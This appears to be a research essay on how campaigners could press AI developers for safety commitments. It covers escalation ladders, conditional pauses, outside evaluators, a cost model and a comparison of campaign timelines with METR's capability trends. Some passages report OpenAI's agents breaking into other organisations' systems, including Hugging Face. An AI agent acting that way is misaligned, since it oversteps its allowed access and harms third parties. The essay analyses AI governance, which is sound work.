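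The Midas Project has had trouble following its founder's advice. It set out to shame the least responsible companies, yet Gallagher calls Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause the most important case, while acknowledging that it was not the worst. Criticising a company for breaking a promise is different from attacking it for a first step, and promises would mean little without such criticism. But the criticism also makes promising riskier, since a company that makes no promises can't be accused of breaking them.

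Rankings avoid some of this, because a company that publishes an imperfect policy can still rank above one that publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) again put Anthropic first, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth, and dropped xAI from fourth to seventh. But Anthropic's lead rests partly on its transparency and its published framework, so rankings can also reward appearances.

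A sensible rule would be for campaigners to criticise a company in proportion to its conduct, but always less than a rival that has promised nothing. The campaign over Gemini did not clearly follow this rule, since Google faced a protest and a letter from Parliament over a lapse that Meta and OpenAI more or less shared.

### What a clear success would look like

These campaigns won at most a late document from xAI and the names of some of Google's testers. Both disclosures were easy to make, each company had already promised something similar, and other pressures could explain either one. With so few cases, one more win or failure could change these conclusions.

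A campaign would be a convincing success if a developer first publicly refused a specific, costly demand, then agreed to it after the campaign while similar untargeted companies did not, and later kept its word when doing so became costly. For example, if Google accepted PauseAI's timetable for safety reports and later held back a finished model for a month because the report was not ready, while its rivals released theirs, campaigners would have good evidence that an old promise can help to win a costly constraint.

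## Three possible orders of demands on AI developers

In 2023, Harris suggested researching which demands AI campaigners should prioritise. Campaigners, politicians and AI companies have since published many demands. A campaign could arrange them as an *escalation ladder*, a planned order in which each demand, or *rung*, places a greater burden on the company than the last.

Most of the demands in the three ladders below come from published proposals. The ladders are illustrations, not any group's plan, and the table entries are judgements based on the earlier cases.

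### From disclosure to limits

One possible order starts with a published safety framework and ends with limits tied to test results. Amodei has called for nearly all the measures in it. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But he wants all of these measures in one law, so putting them in sequence adapts his proposal.

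| Rung | Cost to the company | How an outsider could check | What it makes easier next | How it could lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time | Read it and compare versions | Holding the company to its own words | Auditors check only whether the company follows its own weak framework |
| Publish test results and report incidents | More testing, some bad publicity | Repeat the tests on the public model, ask victims about incidents | Comparing developers and setting a limit | Companies pick flattering tests and defend them as the standard |
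| Let outsiders verify | At least $200 million a year in Anthropic's deal with Accenture, and some secrecy | Read the evaluators' terms and reports, count the redactions | Enforcing a limit | Companies cite the audit as proof that they need no limit |
| Hold back models that fail | Lost sales and a smaller lead | Evaluators compare the results with what the company releases | Stricter thresholds | Officials set thresholds that no current model would fail |

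Lawmakers have already secured the half of the demands that is easier for developers to meet. California requires developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but they still choose their own tests. The demand for verification has been partly met, since Illinois will require audits and Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators. Anthropic once promised to stop if its safeguards were not ready, but later withdrew the promise.

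It is hard to demand specific tests before anyone has agreed on good ones. According to a former animal-welfare campaigner, groups seeking slower-growing chickens once faced the same problem, because they did not know which breeds were best. They won pledges to use whichever breeds a certifier approved once it finished its research. A developer could similarly promise to run whatever tests an independent body approves and to publish the results. The value of that promise would depend on the quality of the body, and AI does not yet have a certifier of comparable standing. California's new standards for organisations that assess AI might help create one.

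Mowshowitz values the risk reports that developers already publish, but he cannot see how a law could require reports that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game. This is a reason for campaigners to move quickly from demanding reports to demanding verification.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic grants outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details and they may publicly dispute the redactions. METR has the highest level, which gives it access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level, and Anthropic has said only that it will consider moving it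 up. A campaign could ask for a date by which every evaluator reaches at least the middle level.

A campaign could also ask for more evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would rather have six than none. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners.

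### Limits with a trigger

A campaign could instead begin with a real limit that takes effect only after a named event, then lower the trigger so that the limit takes effect sooner. Anthropic's first framework had triggers of this kind. Amodei now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for these thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

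OpenAI published its own version on the same day as Amodei's November essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that a company would have to prove it had protections against the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

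OpenAI's cap would rise as safety methods improved, whereas campaigners would want each win to tighten the limit. The steps below are therefore invented, though the first two resemble things companies have done or promised.

| Rung | Cost to the company | How an outsider could check | What it makes easier next | How it could lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using a model that breaks into another organisation's systems, until evaluators confirm a fix | Nothing in most years, weeks of lost work after an incident | Victims can report break-ins | Letting outsiders decide when work resumes | Companies treat a year without incidents as proof of safety |
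| Stop when a model reaches a named capability, such as doubling the pace of AI research, until safeguards are ready | Perhaps months of delay | Evaluators run the tests | Stopping before any harm occurs | Companies redefine the capability |
| Stop at an early-warning score well below that capability | More frequent delays | Evaluators publish the scores | Requiring proof of safety before every large training run | Officials grant so many exemptions that warnings become routine |

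OpenAI paused after its agents' break-ins, but it decided for itself when to resume. A standing rule that it pause after such incidents would be a modest first request, since the company could hardly argue that pausing is impossible.

Break-ins are also a better trigger for limits than capabilities in one respect, because a victim can report a break-in without the developer's permission. Whether a model has doubled the pace of research is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic had revised its own threshold before announcing that it had met it. But some victims may not notice a break-in, and a limit that takes effect only after one comes too late if the first serious break-in is a catastrophe.

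### Limits that wait for rivals

The third possibility is to ask first for a very costly limit that takes effect only when rivals accept it too. The protest group Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praised this as a rare protest demand that its targets could meet. Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march that Sloan joined in July, added China to the condition.

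The organisers see the promise as a first step. In ABC7 News' *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, Trazzi said that "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it. After more than 300 people marched in London in February, PauseAI (2026) said that chief executives' public support for a pause would be the first step towards binding international regulation. The two middle steps below are invented to connect that first step to the last.

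| Rung | Cost to the company | How an outsider could check | What it makes easier next | How it could lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause if named rivals do | Almost nothing until they accept | Read the promise and see who has refused | Concentrating pressure on the companies that refuse | Everyone waits for everyone else |
| Agree with rivals what counts as a pause and who checks it | Some secrecy, legal fees | Evaluators try out the checks at each company | Answering the objection that nobody can verify a pause | The most reluctant company sets the terms |
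| Pause together for a 30-day trial | A month's progress, but no ground lost to the others | Evaluators inspect records of computing use | Judging what a longer pause would cost | Thirty days becomes the most anyone will accept |
| Let governments make the pause binding, including in China | Long delays, and penalties for cheating | Government inspectors | Adjusting the limit as AI changes | A treaty fixes definitions that soon go out of date |

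Campaigners have won part of the first promise. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. OpenAI instead argued that week that no single company should decide the pace of AI, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Three months later, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. That endorsement is much vaguer than a promise to pause, and Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Campaigners could easily press him on this, and his answer would show whether Anthropic objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

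A promise of this kind may never require a company to give anything up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's June statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will always refuse. Meta might be that rival. Its chief executive has said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

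Campaigners could reduce the problem by requiring fewer rivals to join, much as the head of the palm oil trader Wilmar finally asked only Unilever to join him. But a pause by only some developers would achieve less than a partial success on eggs, because each company that stops buying eggs from caged hens helps some hens whatever its rivals do, while one developer that keeps going could build the dangerous system by itself. As a compromise, the pause could start once every company within six months of the most advanced models has accepted, and lapse if another company catches up.

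Competition law is another obstacle. Brazil's competition authority brought a case against soy traders over their joint promise. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination on the pace of AI are legally difficult and need government support. A campaign for a joint pause would therefore need early help from politicians as well as promises from companies.

It would also need outside verification. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model, so they cannot confirm the six-week delay. METR's staff inside the company might be able to confirm it, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace.

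### One limit in numbers

The concession rule can show how these ladders differ. Suppose campaigners ask Anthropic to hold back any finished model for three months if it fails a safety test. In August Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Every other number here is an assumption:

- Anthropic loses 10 per cent of its sales during the three months, while customers make do with older models.
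- Rivals use the delay to take another 5 per cent of its sales for a year.
- Half of the lost revenue would have been profit.
- A model fails the test in one year out of four.
- The campaign can threaten 1 per cent of a year's sales and offers no reward.

The first loss comes to about $1.6 billion in sales and the second to about $3.3 billion, so a failed test costs roughly $2.4 billion in profit. At one failure every four years, the limit costs an average of $610 million a year. The campaign threatens a loss of only $325 million in profit, so Anthropic refuses. Two changes to the demand would alter its answer:

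| Demand | Expected cost per year | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone holds back failed models | $610 million | Refuses |
| Its rivals accept the same limit, so they take no sales | $200 million | Agrees |
| Anthropic alone accepts, but the trigger is so high that a model fails only one year in 20 | $120 million | Agrees |

Campaigners who had won the high trigger could use the same threat to lower it until a model failed in about one of every seven or eight years. To lower it further, they would need a bigger threat or the agreement of Anthropic's rivals.

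The example leaves out the chance that a three-month delay loses the race for good, which may matter more than any cost it includes. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. Managers who fear losing the race would greatly raise their estimate of what a limit costs if it binds only their company, and raise it much less if it binds every developer.

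### Wording the first demand

Campaigners can also reduce the risk of lock-in through how they word their first request, for example by naming the final demand in it, as the abolitionists did in 1823. When the colonies ignored milder reforms, Parliament already knew what the campaigners wanted instead. But a company that knows what comes next may refuse both demands, which is the hold-up problem.

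An *expiry date* makes a weak standard lapse unless someone renews it. Europe's rules on enriched cages had none. For its first two years, a law on AI could accept tests that developers choose themselves, and after that only tests that an independent body has approved. But if the body is not ready or control of the legislature has changed, the old rule may expire with nothing to replace it.

Campaigners can set a separate deadline for the hardest part of a demand, which the Better Chicken Commitment did not do for the change of breed. For example, a developer that agrees to outside verification might have to give evaluators access to one unreleased model within six months and to all its unreleased models within two years. Campaigners would soon see which developers were serious about complying, but fewer would sign.

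Campaigners may also be wise to save their praise for a company's first verified result, rather than its pledge, so that the company has a reason to reach that result. KFC won praise for signing the chicken pledge, then made almost no progress on breed in the UK and Ireland. The objection is that a company that gets nothing for signing has less reason to sign. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston compares campaigning to a repeated game in which campaigners should cooperate whenever the company does.

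Staying silent is still better than attacking a partial step. Based on his work on cage-free eggs, Johnston thinks calling the reform a "scam" only spread the false belief that it did nothing for hens. He would accept some groups never praising companies, as long as they don't attack improvements.

Finally, a pledge can require the company to give notice before weakening it, so that the company cannot quietly drop it the way Unilever dropped its global egg promise. If a developer had to give 90 days' notice and its reasons, employees and customers could object while the promise was still in force. Such a clause would be useful now, because Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's latest measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. However, it would also slow sensible corrections, and it might lead companies to write vaguer promises that never need revising.

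### Asking for the hard limit now

Some campaigners would skip the early demands. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that a movement needs one clear demand, and that the belief that nobody can stop the race is a major reason why nobody tries. On this view, campaigning for a pause is useful even if the pause never comes, because the people who organise for it will also support other serious safety policies.

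Recent history gives this argument some support. Brazil's soy traders began with a costly limit that lasted almost 20 years, while AI developers' less demanding promises have mostly led to more procedures. Many of the industry's own staff also now want more than the better reports that some campaigners ask for. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

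The argument against starting with the hard limit is that campaigners have already tried it. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it. The companies did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

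Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his account, one good reason for refusing a pause no longer applies.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other reasons not to slow down: competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and President Trump's opposition. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. It also quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who told the companies' leaders that they "could just stop". His doubt about their sincerity is reasonable, but the petition concedes that no company or country will slow down alone.

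Under the concession rule, a few hundred marchers who demand a halt will win nothing from a company, because they cannot threaten losses as large as those a halt would cause. They might still influence politicians, who can require every company to stop at once and so spare each one much of the loss it would suffer by stopping alone.

Campaigners can most easily justify skipping the demands that are easiest for companies to meet. California already requires large developers to publish a framework, so winning another adds little. Outside verification is the hardest demand to justify skipping, because someone has to judge whether a trigger has been reached, and rivals are unlikely to pause on each other's word alone. Campaigners who target companies would therefore do best to start by asking for verification together with a limit that either has a high trigger or takes effect only once named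 rivals accept it too. The demand for an unconditional halt is better directed at legislators, because no company has much reason to accept it alone.

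## Campaign cycles compared with the pace of AI

Campaigners need enough time to work through an ordered list of demands. In the older cases, they often won a stronger demand a decade or more after a weaker one. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in about a year.

### How long each stage took

The table shows how long each part of the campaign cycle took. A dash marks a period with no clear start or end.

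| Demand | Winning it | Carrying it out | From that win to a stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, United States | 2 years for over 200 companies | Over 10 years, with about half the hens still in cages | 1–2 years, to the first pledges on meat chickens |
| Better Chicken Commitment, Europe | 3 years for many of the companies that signed | 9 years so far, with little change of breed in Britain | Not yet won |
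| Palm oil certification | – | Over 7 years | 9 years 8 months, to Wilmar's no-deforestation policy |
| No-deforestation palm oil | 3 years 9 months, from the Nestlé campaign to Wilmar's policy | At least 5 years | About 10 years, to the EU's law |
| Ending the British slave trade | 20 years | At least 4 years | 26 years, to the act abolishing slavery |
| Energy reports for New York buildings | – | – | 10 years, to the cap on emissions |
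| AI safety frameworks | 8 months, from Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments | Over 19 months | 2 years 4 months, to the promise of embedded evaluators |

Egg campaigners started asking companies about meat chickens before the companies had finished going cage-free. Companies still haven't finished, so running the two campaigns together saved at least ten years, but it meant asking for a second promise before anyone knew how well companies would keep the first.

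A single company can concede much faster than an industry. Nestlé conceded in about two months and Carrefour in a few months. Open Philanthropy reports that many American companies agreed to go cage-free as soon as campaigners showed them their campaign plans. Walmart, Kroger, Safeway and Albertsons held out longer, but gave in within months of the grants that funded bigger campaigns in 2016. These examples probably make campaigns look shorter than they usually are, because people write about the wins, and a campaign that never succeeds has no end date.

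The egg campaigners also had years of preparation. Undercover investigators had been exposing conditions on egg farms for 15 years. Advocates had spent about a decade getting to know decision-makers at large food companies, and university campaigns had trained activists who later led the corporate ones. Even so, when the deal with the egg industry collapsed in 2014, the groups needed several months to finish other work before they could turn to cages. The Midas Project, by comparison, is two and a half years old.

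### What METR measures

METR tracks AI's progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

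p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the length of task the model completes half the time. If b were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a two-thirds chance of completing an 8-hour task and a one-third chance of completing a 32-hour task.

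A 16-hour horizon does not mean a model works for 16 hours, or that it can do every job a person could do in that time. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. They need no background knowledge of a project, so METR compares the people who attempt them to new hires rather than experienced employees.

Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time of the horizon at about four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated 4 and 4.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months.

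Since May 2026 METR has warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes even most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. In November METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

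The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which at four months per doubling would shift any date projected from the trend by about five months.

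However, some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### How far AI moves during a campaign

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year campaign. A horizon of 16 hours would reach 128 hours, or just over three working weeks. Campaigners who spent that year asking for a particular safety test might win it after the models it was designed for had gone out of date.

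In palm oil, 116 months passed between certification and Wilmar's policy. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would double 29 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 540 million. Starting from 16 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person more than four million years of full-time work.

This second figure cannot be a forecast, because nobody could time a person on such a task and no trend of this kind continues unchanged for a decade. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research. Either way, today's trend is very unlikely to last as long as a campaign like the one on palm oil.

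Progress on real work may also be less impressive than METR's tasks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its own research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these figures, agents succeed half the time only on tasks of a few hours, far below 16 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

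He is right about how capable OpenAI's agents are, but they are still improving quickly. In October they succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even if that length only doubled every seven months, it would more than triple during a one-year campaign.

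### How many cycles the forecasts allow

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were forecasting when AI would become an *automated coder*, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028. That date depends heavily on the length of task an automated coder must be able to do, which he had just cut from three years to one. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) later acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to an automated coder.

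In November the group brought its forecasts forward much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

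They changed their minds mainly because of METR's November report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from that report had several plausible interpretations. The forecast moved by more than a year in three months, so it could easily move again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

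Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks there is a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction.

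The table shows how many complete cycles fit between December 2026 and each date. Two years is about how long the main wave of American egg pledges took, and ten years is roughly the gap between the two palm oil standards.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Two-year cycles | Ten-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | By the end of 2027 | 0 | 0 |
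| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 0 | 0 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | 10 | 2 |
| Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 | 11 | 2 |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions, since an AI could be an excellent researcher without being able to do every office job. But the AI Futures Project's forecast about white-collar work describes something close to the Institute's AGI, so the two groups still disagree sharply. The Institute also surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report.

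If the shorter forecasts are right, campaigners have time for about four campaigns of three months each against single companies before the end of 2027, but not for another wave of campaigns like the one on eggs. The first demand should therefore be worth winning on its own.

### Whether AI campaigns can move faster

An AI developer might carry out a promise in days or weeks, while egg companies have taken more than ten years. Animal welfare promises can require new breeds of chicken or rebuilt barns, but AI developers can stop doing something without changes of that kind. OpenAI halted some of its training soon after an incident in September 2026, and METR staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after its chief executive promised to let evaluators in.

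That speed applies mainly to stopping, because building something still takes time. Anthropic and Accenture have a five-year plan to develop embedded evaluation, and nobody yet knows how to protect model weights from the most capable states. A company that can stop quickly can also restart quickly, as OpenAI did when it resumed training within 11 days. A farmer who has paid to convert a shed, by contrast, has little reason to put the cages back. Campaigners would spend less time waiting for a company to carry out its promise but might have to spend more time making sure the company kept it.

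Incidents can also help campaigns win sooner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by 18 November the company had new rules for training its models. OpenAI also reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September, and that the growth sped up after the attack. Four months is very fast for a campaign, but METR's horizon still doubles in about that time.

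Campaigners cannot choose when an incident happens, but it helps them most if they have a precise demand ready. Wilmar adopted its strict policy less than six months after the Singapore haze of June 2013, but others had already spent two years working out which forests a company should leave standing.

### Deadlines tied to capability

Campaigners usually ask a company to act by a certain date. They could instead ask it to act before its models reach a certain level of ability. Suppose a developer must let outsiders inspect its unreleased models either within 12 months or before its best model's horizon reaches four times today's level:

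| Doubling time | Growth in the horizon after 12 months | When the horizon reaches four times today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64 times | 4 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 8 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 16 months |

If the deadline is tied to capability, inspections begin before the models pass the chosen level, however fast they improve, although nobody knows the date in advance. A calendar deadline doesn't guarantee this, because nobody knows how capable the models will be when the inspections start.

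Anthropic has already set itself a deadline of this kind. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records that when METR's report came out on 5 November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed that point. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had passed it.

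A change of pace becomes visible only after some time, which is part of the difficulty. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, a year before the assessment. Its estimate of the speed-up also ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have defended either answer.

A deadline based on employees' estimates of their own productivity would fall much sooner than one based on overall progress. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

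A deadline tied to perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed, could have the opposite problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages, so the deadline would barely have moved closer.

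Calendar deadlines are much easier for outsiders to check. When more than a thousand cage-free pledges came due at the end of 2025, nobody could dispute the date.

Campaigners could ask a developer to act by a fixed date or before its models pass a named test, whichever comes first. The test brings the deadline forward if progress is fast, and the date still applies if progress is slow or if the company and its critics cannot agree on the result. An outside evaluator should run the test.

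Developers would probably resist the capability deadline more than the date, because they would have to stop work if their safeguards were not ready in time. But a company that expects slow progress should expect to have years to prepare, so agreeing would be a small burden. Anthropic and OpenAI expect fast progress and have both said publicly that it could be dangerous, so refusing would be awkward for them.
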